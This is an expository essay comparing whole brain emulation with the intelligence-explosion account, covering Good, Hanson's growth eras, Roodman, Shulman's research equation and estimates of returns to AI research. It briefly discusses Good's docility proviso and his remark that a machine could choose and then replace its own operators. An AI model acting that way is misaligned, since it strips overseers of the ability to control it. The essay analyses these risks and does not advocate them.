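# Whole brain emulation and the intelligence explosion: two accounts of how advanced machine intelligence arrives

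## The two accounts, step by step

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the early 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design a machine cleverer still, and that human intelligence would then fall far behind. Whole brain emulation was already a theme of science fiction when the economist Robin Hanson argued for it in 1994. He argued that if minds turn out to be very hard to design, people might scan a human brain and run it as software well before they could write anything comparable themselves. The first advanced machine minds would then be copies of particular people, with those people's memories and skills, rather than new minds as in Good's account.

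Designed AI is machine intelligence that people program or train rather than copy from a particular brain. Whole brain emulation means running a model of a particular brain, copied part by part, so that the model behaves as the original would. Hanson calls a working human brain emulation an "em", though in 1994 he still wrote "upload", and some older texts use "bot". Biological humans are people living in their original bodies.

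### Good's argument

Other pioneers of computing had ideas similar to Good's. The mathematician John von Neumann observed in 1949 that automata above a critical size might build automata more complex than themselves, and that this process could become explosive. Alan Turing, who had broken German codes with Good during the Second World War, expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass their makers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects these passages, along with one from 1959 in which Good already described an "explosion" of machines designing better machines.

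Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched a practical route. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. A little more money would buy a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. The version that everyone quotes came three years later, when Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reduced the idea to a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument runs:

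1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn (Good leaves this step to the reader). The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
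5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Most writers now use "superintelligence" for what Good called an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning a system far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in steps 3 and 4, in which an AI, or a group of AIs, improves its own ability to make further improvements. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth of machine ability that this loop causes.

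The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote Good almost always drop the proviso about docility and the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, which says that human survival depends on the early construction of the machine. The claim about survival is a reason to hurry, but whether the explosion would follow doesn't depend on it. Good later gave up the claim. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

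The proviso, by contrast, is part of the argument. Without it, step 5 fails even if the first four steps hold. It is also awkward, because people are to learn from the machine how to control it, so the machine must already be fairly tractable before they ask. Good saw some of the difficulty. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog reproduces, he dismissed the idea of simply keeping a hand on the power switch, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

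Steps 1 to 3 of Good's argument are close to true by definition, but the argument also assumes that somebody will build the first ultraintelligent machine, and that each generation will improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, to count as an "explosion". Good defended the first assumption against the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no need to build a machine with human intelligence when it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical but guessed, without offering a calculation, that it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence.

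Good supported the second point only with the word "unquestionably". A machine might take a year to design a successor one percent better, which then needs two years to find the next one percent, and so on. Steps 1 to 3 hold for such machines, but there is no intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore treats Good's paragraph as a question about how fast a mind grows when it reinvests its cognitive work in itself. The most important quantity is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times research efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research quadruples efficiency.

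Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 thought it would more likely than not arrive before the end of the century. Good's guess about the design has held up much better. In the abstract of the 1965 paper, Good wrote that designers need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and that the first such machine will most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". Good expected this circuitry to learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, and to pick up the meanings of words without its designers first solving the theory of meaning. Large language models, which developers train on text and then correct with rewards, are closer to this design than to the hand-written programs of Good's day.

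### Hanson's premise

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) starts from the idea that designing intelligence may be among the hardest design tasks. Computer hardware, meanwhile, improves along with the economy. There could therefore be a period in which people own machines with the raw power of a brain but do not know how to program them to think. Hanson assumes that people could create machine intelligence without this knowledge.

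Whole brain emulation is modelled on what programmers call porting, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it achieves its results, as long as she understands the language it is written in. If she translates each instruction faithfully, the program will do what it did before. The brain's equivalent of this language consists of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each kind of unit changes its state in response to its neighbours, but they wouldn't need to know how the units together produce a skill such as contract law. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run the entire collection on a computer.

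Hanson gives two reasons to think that good enough models of the units exist. Physics and biochemistry are finite and local, so each unit responds to a limited number of things nearby, and brain states survive small disturbances, so small errors in the model should not matter. Hanson adds that such a model may be hard to find. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) accept most of this but qualify it. They agree that knowing how a piece of cortex responds to signals is logically separate from knowing why the cortex is organised that way, but add that in practice researchers still need some understanding of function to decide which data to collect and to tell whether the result works.

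Hanson's claim that minds are hard to design is independent of his claim that a brain can be ported, and it has much weaker support. He based it on an impression from nine years of AI research, and noted that many AI researchers disagreed. It also depends on a contrast between copying a mind and writing one from scratch, and modern AI fits neither description well. Developers choose a network's architecture and learning rule, but they cannot explain in detail how the trained network does some of what it does. Not understanding how intelligence works may therefore delay designed AI much less than Hanson supposed.

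### What it takes to run a brain

A brain emulation must produce the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which only matches outputs, and gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none.

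Sandberg and Bostrom rank degrees of success in brain emulation, from an inventory of brain parts, through a model that learns and behaves like a typical member of the species, to one that keeps most of a particular individual's memories and skills. The levels above that are a model that can do the original's job, one that has conscious experience, and one that counts as the same person. An em in Hanson's sense has to keep the skills and do the job. Hanson sets aside whether it feels anything, on the ground that it would act as if it did.

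Scanning has to record which neurons in one brain connect to which, through what synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another), and how strong each synapse is. A map of the neurons and their connections is called a connectome. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice with software and human proofreaders. The procedure destroys the brain, so the copy cannot exist alongside the living original. It also captures the shape of neurons much better than their chemistry. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a neuron responds, so a connectome alone is not enough for an emulation.

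The functional model is the set of rules for how each neuron and synapse responds and changes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers set by training. Weights and the program that runs them are each useless without the other, and the same is true of the scan and the functional model. Biophysicists have a good understanding of the rules that work over milliseconds, such as those for a neuron firing. They know much less about the rules that work over hours or weeks, which govern plasticity, the changes in synapses by which a brain learns and remembers. This is partly because the best microscopes can look at a given synapse only once. According to the essay, most existing demonstrations leave plasticity out. A human emulation with its synapses frozen might behave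 plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could form no new memories and would probably have little economic use.

Sandberg and Bostrom also identify the assumption on which any functional model depends, which they call scale separation: a system can be modeled at one level without tracking the details below it. Someone emulating an old computer can track the bits and ignore the electric currents underneath. Turbulent water can't be simplified this way, because the smallest eddies affect the largest. If brains are like computers in this respect, then at some level, perhaps that of the synapse, a simple rule can replace the chemistry below, but if they are like turbulence, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Hanson's argument from the stability of brain states is a reason to expect that brains are like computers here, though only experiments can settle which level a model can use.

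Hardware has to hold the whole model in memory and run it at a useful speed, together with a simulated or robotic body and some surroundings for it to act in. The amount of computing needed depends on the functional model. Modeling each neuron as a branching structure of many compartments, instead of a single point, takes roughly a hundred times as much computing by the LessWrong essay's estimate. Hardware costs also set the lower limit on an em's pay. A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker going, which for an em means hardware, power and upkeep instead of food and shelter.

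### How each account could lead to the other

The two accounts are compatible, though they are often presented as rivals. I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, also estimated that simulating a brain would cost ten dollars per artificial neuron, or a hundred billion dollars in total.

Suppose ems come first. An em can run faster than a biological brain if the hardware allows, and Hanson points out that a copy needs no childhood or training because it starts with everything the original knew. This makes Bowden's remark about the usual method of making brains look less decisive. A laboratory could then put thousands of copies of one gifted AI researcher to work. If they designed an AI able to improve AI, Good's loop would start, with ems replacing the human designers. Hanson expected the age of uploads to end in a similar way, when human-level AI became available at competitive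 hardware costs or when people learned enough about brains to modify them substantially. That age might still seem long to ems running at high speed.

If designed AI comes first, the essay on LessWrong estimates that even very capable AI would need at least about a year to produce the first human emulation, because much of the work is laboratory work that planning cannot speed up. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, so the functional model takes three to twelve months. Testing the method on a mouse takes another two to four months, and so does scanning the human brain. The steps are largely sequential, so they add up to roughly seven to twenty months. These figures are rough, and more failed mouse trials would increase them.

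An em made in this way would enter a very different world from the one Hanson described. In his account, investors pay to create uploads because human labour is still scarce and valuable. If AI already does the work more cheaply, most of that motive is gone, leaving curiosity, medicine or the wish to live longer. The order of arrival therefore matters a great deal, even if both technologies eventually arrive.

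### Three questions

**Which comes first, human-level designed AI or a working em?** This is mainly an engineering question. The most direct evidence is what a human scan, a functional model and the hardware would require, how well laboratories can already reproduce the brains of worms and flies, and how much AI research AI systems can already do. Forecasts are also relevant, but forecasters are usually weighing these same facts, so a survey of them should not count as separate evidence.

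**How fast and how concentrated is the change?** Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machines to far more capable ones. It may take days or decades, and it may happen inside one project or across many. Economic history shows whether growth has sped up before, and by how much. Mathematical models show which values of *r* would produce an explosion, and measurements of AI doing research help to show which values are realistic. A fast takeoff that everyone shares differs greatly from one that a single group keeps to itself, so evidence is also needed about how easily rivals can copy an advance. In the 1962 essay, Good proposed that there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

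**What becomes of biological humans?** Neither of the other answers settles this. Ems could come first and multiply slowly, or designed AI could come first, explode, and leave people very rich if Good's proviso holds. Hanson expected wages to fall steeply for both biological humans and uploads while total wealth rose, so people who owned shares might do well but those with only their labour to sell might not. Economists can model how pay and returns on capital would change once machines can do the work, but their models usually assume that owners keep what they own. Whether people would keep their property once they no longer earn and nobody needs them as soldiers or taxpayers depends on law and force, and the evidence on that comes from political history.

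## What the history of growth suggests

Growth in the world economy has sped up sharply at least twice, when people took up farming and when they industrialised. These are the main precedents for how large another acceleration might be if machine minds bring one. Hanson uses them to argue that the economy could start doubling in weeks or months. His estimate does not depend on a theory of intelligence, and it quantifies a change that Good described only in words.

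### Hanson's eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divides two million years of history into a few long eras. Within each era the economy grows exponentially, meaning it takes the same time to double however large it is. Very rarely, a new way of producing things grows faster than the rest of the economy. Once it accounts for most production, the whole economy grows at the new rate.

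Hanson fitted a curve of this kind to 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Most of the estimates come from the economic historian Brad De Long. Ten years later, Hanson presented the argument to a general audience, with rounder numbers, in the IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008).

| Era | Doubling time, fitted curve | Doubling time, 2008 article | Speed-up over the era before |
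|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years | 144 times (curve) or 60 times (article) |

The two doubling times for industry differ because one is observed and the other comes from a fitted curve. As Hanson explains in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, world product has doubled about every fifteen years over the last century, but the curve treats the industrial revolution as unfinished and approaches a doubling time of about six years.

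To forecast the next era, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, by 246, the exact ratio between foraging and farming, gives nine days, and dividing it by 144 gives sixteen. The 2008 article applies speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and arrives at "a week to a month". That range depends on starting from the six-year figure. The fifteen years that the article itself quotes would give three weeks to three months.

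Hanson estimates when the next era of growth will begin by counting how many times the economy doubled in each earlier era. It doubled about nine times under foraging and seven times under farming. By 2008 the industrial economy had doubled ten times, so on this count a new era is overdue. Hanson also considers an older precedent, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about sixteen times before humans appeared. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings, the next era would begin around 2075. Even if the transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change.

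### What the data can bear

Two accelerations give only two ratios, which is very little evidence of how much a third might vary. Hanson gets another ratio by comparing foraging with the growth of brains, but he concedes that brain size isn't obviously a kind of economic product. In the abstract of his later version, he rightly says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

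The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. Hanson first tried a simple sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well as his preferred curve (an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7). It requires an extra era between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. With this sum, the next doubling time could be from about eighteen days to four years. The simple sum also predicted twentieth-century growth better when Hanson fitted both curves to data up to 1900. It predicted that world product would grow 35-fold, while the preferred curve predicted 22-fold, and the actual figure was 37-fold.

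The preferred curve has also fit poorly since then. It puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when the economy should be growing at about half its final rate and doubling every twelve or thirteen years. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) finds that world product took nineteen years to double, from 2000 to 2019. De Long's series adds some growth after 1800 to account for better and more varied goods, but the same adjustment shortens the doubling time only to about sixteen years.

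The early population figures are much less reliable than the modern ones. Hanson's series contains just two estimates for the time before 10,000 BC. The first, ten thousand people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence. Roodman points out that this evidence shows the size of the group from which living people descend, not how many others were alive. The second is half a million people around 750,000 BC, but Roodman found that the source's own figures for land area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. That is more than twice the four million people usually assumed for 10,000 BC, so with the corrected figure the steady growth of the foraging era disappears.

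Foragers very likely multiplied far more slowly than farmers. If there were only about four million people after two million years, population can't have doubled often. But the ratio of 250 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and nobody knows whether growth within the era was steady.

### Yudkowsky's "protected" level

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that past growth would be the wrong guide even if the figures were good. He separates the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produces cats and butterflies, but its products don't change how it works, with rare exceptions such as sex, which allowed selection to recombine genes. Similarly, people have improved their tools and sciences enormously, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers.

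Yudkowsky calls this unchanged brain a "protected" level. Growth could still accelerate because one discovery leads to others, but the discoveries barely changed the brain that made them. An AI that could rewrite its own source code would not have this protected level. Each improvement could make the AI better at making further improvements, as in the loop that Good described.

Yudkowsky argues that a single growth forecast can't be right for every possible next big invention. If the invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, the protected level would change only slightly, and he could believe that the economy would then double every seven years. But he sees no reason why a self-improving superintelligence would keep to the one-month doubling time that Hanson's method suggests.

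Hanson replied the same day that he had never claimed it was. His estimate is unconditional, meaning it averages over everything the next big innovation might be. This answers the example of the drugs, but it also means someone who already expects a self-improving AI should not simply adopt the average.

Hanson then tried to test the theory against history. If changes to the improver matter most, the largest accelerations should coincide with them. Human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, and the next largest jumps should follow writing and science. According to Hanson, the record shows something else:

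- The arrival of humans, the start of farming and the start of industry all raised growth by similar factors.
- Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for crops. Hanson thinks it more plausible that people slowly learned enough about plants and animals to stop wandering.
- Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guesses that networks of specialists made the difference, and that these needed a large and dense economy.

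Yudkowsky answered that he had not been thinking of farming and that Hanson had read too much into the theory. On reflection, Yudkowsky thought farming mattered because it supported a hundred times as many people, and so a hundred times as many brains. Surplus crops then fed cities, where people invented writing. In a second essay that November, he added that output is a poor measure of how well the improver works. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunted 20 percent better but burned 10 percent more energy would displace the old kind, and there would be fewer wolves. He said Hanson's eras describe when growth changed but not why, so they can't refute a theory about causes.

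Hanson reasonably asked why a change to the improver should accelerate growth in future if such changes did not cause the accelerations of the past. Yudkowsky can protect his theory by denying that it predicts past growth, but then he can't cite past growth as evidence for it, and he needs other evidence that self-improvement would be fast.

The objection is still right that no period in Hanson's data contains a mind that redesigns itself, so a forecast for such a mind goes beyond the data. Hanson correctly observed that being able to rewrite yourself doesn't mean knowing how to do it usefully. This is a reason to measure how good AI systems are at AI research, since we can't learn from the history of farming whether they could usefully redesign themselves.

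### A smooth curve instead of eras

Some economists see no separate eras, only one long acceleration. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues proposed a simple rule for population, which Roodman applies to world product:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is the size of the economy and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the growth rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. The usual explanation for this is that more people have more ideas, and anybody can use an idea without using it up. The ideas raise output, which supports more people. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer fitted a rule of this sort to a million years of population figures and got a *B* slightly above 1, so the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population.

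Roodman estimates that the growth rate of world product since 10,000 BC has risen roughly in proportion to world product raised to the power 0.55. With this exponent, each doubling of the economy takes about two thirds as long as the one before. If one doubling takes twenty years, the next takes about fourteen and the one after that about nine. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into the 43 years after the first. Roodman's full model also includes random shocks such as plagues, and its median date for infinite output is 2047.

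In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, Roodman takes the model's infinite output as a sign that any economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. He doesn't take it as a prediction, since real output can't become infinite. An unstable economy might boom, with AI the most plausible cause, or collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, simulated output shot upward and then fell to zero.

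The smooth curve fits the last two centuries poorly. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and found that world product in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulated paths. Growth was again surprisingly fast up to 1913 and has been surprisingly slow in recent decades. The first surprise makes the industrial revolution look like a real break, as Hanson holds. The recent slowdown is stronger evidence against the curve. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, anyone extrapolating this kind of growth at any time from 1300 to 1950 would have expected it to become infinite late in the twentieth century.

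The most serious criticism concerns the ancient data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined several sources and found very little support for a long acceleration before the industrial revolution. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also fitted Kremer's kind of rule to the population data up to 1700 and found that the plausible values of *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which corresponds to plain exponential growth.

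In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed how much the evidence for accelerating growth depends on the population estimate for the year 0. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At that rate it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, which nobody believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite believable. Christiano was inclined to accept that the data for this period are useless. He still preferred the smooth curve, because it has fewer adjustable numbers and because growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, a period with better data. Garfinkel replied that the centuries since 1500 could just as well be one long transition.

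Roodman did test whether errors in the data matter by lowering all the early figures, then raising them all. The median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. But because this test shifts every early figure in the same direction, it doesn't show what happens if some are too high and others too low, which is the problem in Christiano's example.

Garfinkel's criticism also weakens Hanson's account, because the evidence for steady growth in the farming era comes from much the same population estimates. Garfinkel considers three exponential eras the neatest alternative to the smooth curve, but thinks it more likely that growth before industry was messy, with a rough upper limit. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson cites archaeological evidence that farming villages in the Near East had roots going back 20,000 years, and takes this to confirm a gradual transition from foraging. But a gradual transition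 is also what we would expect from a smooth curve, and Hanson's own fitted curve shows a sharp switch to farming.

Recent economics casts doubt on the idea that growth feeds on itself. Across countries and periods, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year. Standard theory has it rise by a constant percentage. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that the yearly increase became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This pattern of steady periods separated by rare jumps looks more like Hanson's account than Roodman's, although it divides Hanson's industrial era into several parts.

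Roodman also argued from theory that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth, because standard models produce steady growth only when economists assume it from the start. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, explains steady growth without that assumption. He proposes that a constant number of new goods appears each year, and that later changes in their prices and quantities keep measured growth stable. If something like this is right, the steady growth of recent decades is less puzzling, and there is less reason to expect the old acceleration to resume by itself.

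None of this rules out a jump caused by machine workers. Total factor productivity leaves out growth in the number of workers, which ems or capable AI would change most. An economy that could manufacture its workforce might grow very fast even if productivity rose only in steady steps.

### Ems, designed AI and the growth record

Hanson's reason for expecting machine minds to start the next era applies to both ems and trained AI. Improving one small sector can't speed up the whole economy very much. Even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing capital much cheaper, and Hanson put that cost at under a tenth of American output in 2008. Wages, by contrast, make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect almost everything. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, machines need only do most mental tasks as well as people, and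 the forecast doesn't depend on how quickly they get smarter. A trained AI that met this standard would do just as well as an em. Hanson favours ems because he thinks copying a mind is easier than designing one, and growth history has no bearing on that.

The kind of machine intelligence that arrives may affect how sudden the change would be. Hanson compares machine progress to a rising sea that floods one human task after another. Ems would have nearly the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so once they were cheap enough they could take over a huge range of jobs at once. Designed AI might be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, in which case it would spread through the economy more gradually.

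Past growth is also a somewhat better guide to ems than to an AI that rewrites itself. The first ems would think as ordinary human brains do, so Yudkowsky's protected level would still be in place. Even so, no earlier economy could copy a trained adult or run one at high speed. Carl Shulman has modelled what might follow if such workers did research. For a self-improving AI, the growth record gives reason to take very fast growth seriously, but no good estimate of how fast it would be.

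World product is also a single total, so it can show that output doubled but not whether the gains went to everyone or to the owners of one project.

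## Mathematical models of research that improves the researcher

No economy on record has employed workers who could redesign themselves, so to estimate how fast such workers would improve, researchers need a model of research and whatever data the AI laboratories have produced. Most of these models share a structure that Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, set out in 2008 during a debate with Hanson and Yudkowsky.

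### Shulman's equation

Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) starts with a project that has just built the first cheap ems. A copy of one of its own engineers now costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, so the project no longer has to look for experts. It only needs hardware on which to run more copies. Shulman uses three quantities:

- *s* is the stock of knowledge, counted in researcher-years spent so far on improving the emulation design.
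- *h* is the amount of computing hardware the project has.
- *e* is efficiency, the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The workforce is *h* × *e*, so knowledge grows at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*

Efficiency depends in turn on knowledge, though Shulman doesn't specify how. A simple choice is *e* = *s*^*r*, where *r* is the returns to research.

If *h* and *s* both start at 1, one unit of time is how long the first ems, at their initial efficiency, would take to match all the research done before them.

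| *r* | Each doubling of *s*, compared with the last | *s* at *t* = 4 | *e* at *t* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | takes 15% longer | 19 | 10.5 |
| 1 | takes equally long | 55 | 55 |
| 1.2 | takes 13% less time | 3,125 | 15,625 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart early on. At *t* = 1, *s* is between 2.5 and 3.1 in all of them. But with *r* = 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that *s* becomes infinite at *t* = 5. With *r* = 0.8, *s* grows forever, but at a falling percentage rate.

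With ten times the hardware, the project reaches every level of knowledge in a tenth of the time, whatever the relation between *e* and *s*, but the extra hardware doesn't affect whether growth speeds up or slows down. Shulman says diminishing returns may consume the gains when the hardware base is small, but when it is large, "positive feedback causes an intelligence explosion". That doesn't follow from his equation, because if growth slows on a small hardware base, it also slows on a large one.

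His practical point still holds, however. If the project with *r* = 0.8 has a hundred times the hardware, its efficiency reaches 43 million by *t* = 4, far above the 15,625 that the project with *r* = 1.2 reaches on the original hardware. Its growth rate has by then fallen to about an eightieth of what it was at the start, but that would do little to reassure a rival. A government that gave its server farms to an em project might therefore get a huge jump in ability without an explosion in the strict sense. The calculation assumes that *r* stays at 0.8 through an enormous range, which is doubtful.

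The equation doesn't require an em to be smarter than the person it copies, so this kind of feedback is not limited to designed AI. Nobody can measure *r* for emulation software before a human emulation exists. In *Emulations Go Foom*, the essay Shulman was answering, Hanson guessed that engineers would easily make the first ems several orders of magnitude cheaper, and that further savings would soon become hard to find. In the model's terms, *r* would start high and then fall. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding the brain's software, and thought that people who did understand it could also upgrade the ems.

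The infinity at *t* = 5 comes from assuming that every discovery helps the researchers immediately. In practice, they must build an improvement into the next system before they benefit from it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one such round the generation time. He proves that ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If *r* is again 1.2 but the ems benefit from new knowledge only once per unit of time, *s* is 26 at *t* = 4, instead of 3,125, and 76 at *t* = 5, instead of infinity. Growth still speeds up, with *s* doubling in the first round and nearly tripling in the fifth.

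Ord thinks generation times can only shrink so far. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while machines shorten the generations, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

### Chalmers on minds beyond the human level

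Shulman's *e* counts researchers, whereas Good's argument was about machines that become more intelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates Good's argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human (the equivalence premise).
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (the extension premise).
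3. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse (the amplification premise).

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two. All three hold only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

Brain emulation is one of his two main arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. (His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should manage it faster.)

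The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation has the same limitation, because once the copy is accurate, making it more accurate adds no intelligence. By contrast, people can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

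Chalmers is right about emulation, given that he does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. But the total research done by Shulman's ems can explode without an extendible method, because ems can become faster, cheaper and more numerous while each one stays at the human level. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion". Chalmers expects emulation to help with the second premise indirectly, because large groups of fast ems might invent an extendible method, or engineers might learn from emulations how intelligence works. So emulation supports the first premise directly, but it supports the second only if one of these further steps happens.

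The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a gain of 10 percent led to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 percent above its starting point. Chalmers doubts that returns diminish like this, because small differences between people can have large effects. His example is Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, since Turing also built on the work of many other mathematicians and engineers.

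Like Good's argument, the thesis leaves out how long each generation takes to design the next. To conclude that more intelligent systems will follow "soon after", Chalmers has to add the claim that advanced AI will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

Yudkowsky's main evidence on returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew several-fold in a few million years under ordinary natural selection, and their abilities rose enormously, so he infers that returns to better brains were not falling steeply. A sceptic in his 2008 dialogue *Surprised by Brains* says that sexual selection could explain the growth. A more basic difficulty is that natural selection isn't research, so the fossil record can show that bigger brains were an advantage, but not how much harder each improvement would be for an engineer to find.

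### Estimates of *r*

Economists estimate *r* more directly by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. If both double every year, *r* is 1.

Recent papers mostly start from a model by the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. A λ below 1 means that people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more researchers, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. So *r* is λ/β, and Shulman's equation with a power law is the case where λ is 1.

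Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* in 2024 using computer chess. Eth and Davidson (2025), working at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, put it between 1 and 4 in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a separate estimate there the same year. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate and collects the others for comparison.

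| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

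Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. Ho and Whitfill conclude that an explosion is hard to rule out and that their measures of research input and output are poor.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the last. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so work that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

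That λ is suspicious because a value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although the parameter is supposed to represent duplicated work. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the 17 months become about 23. This is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on whether *r* is about 1.4.

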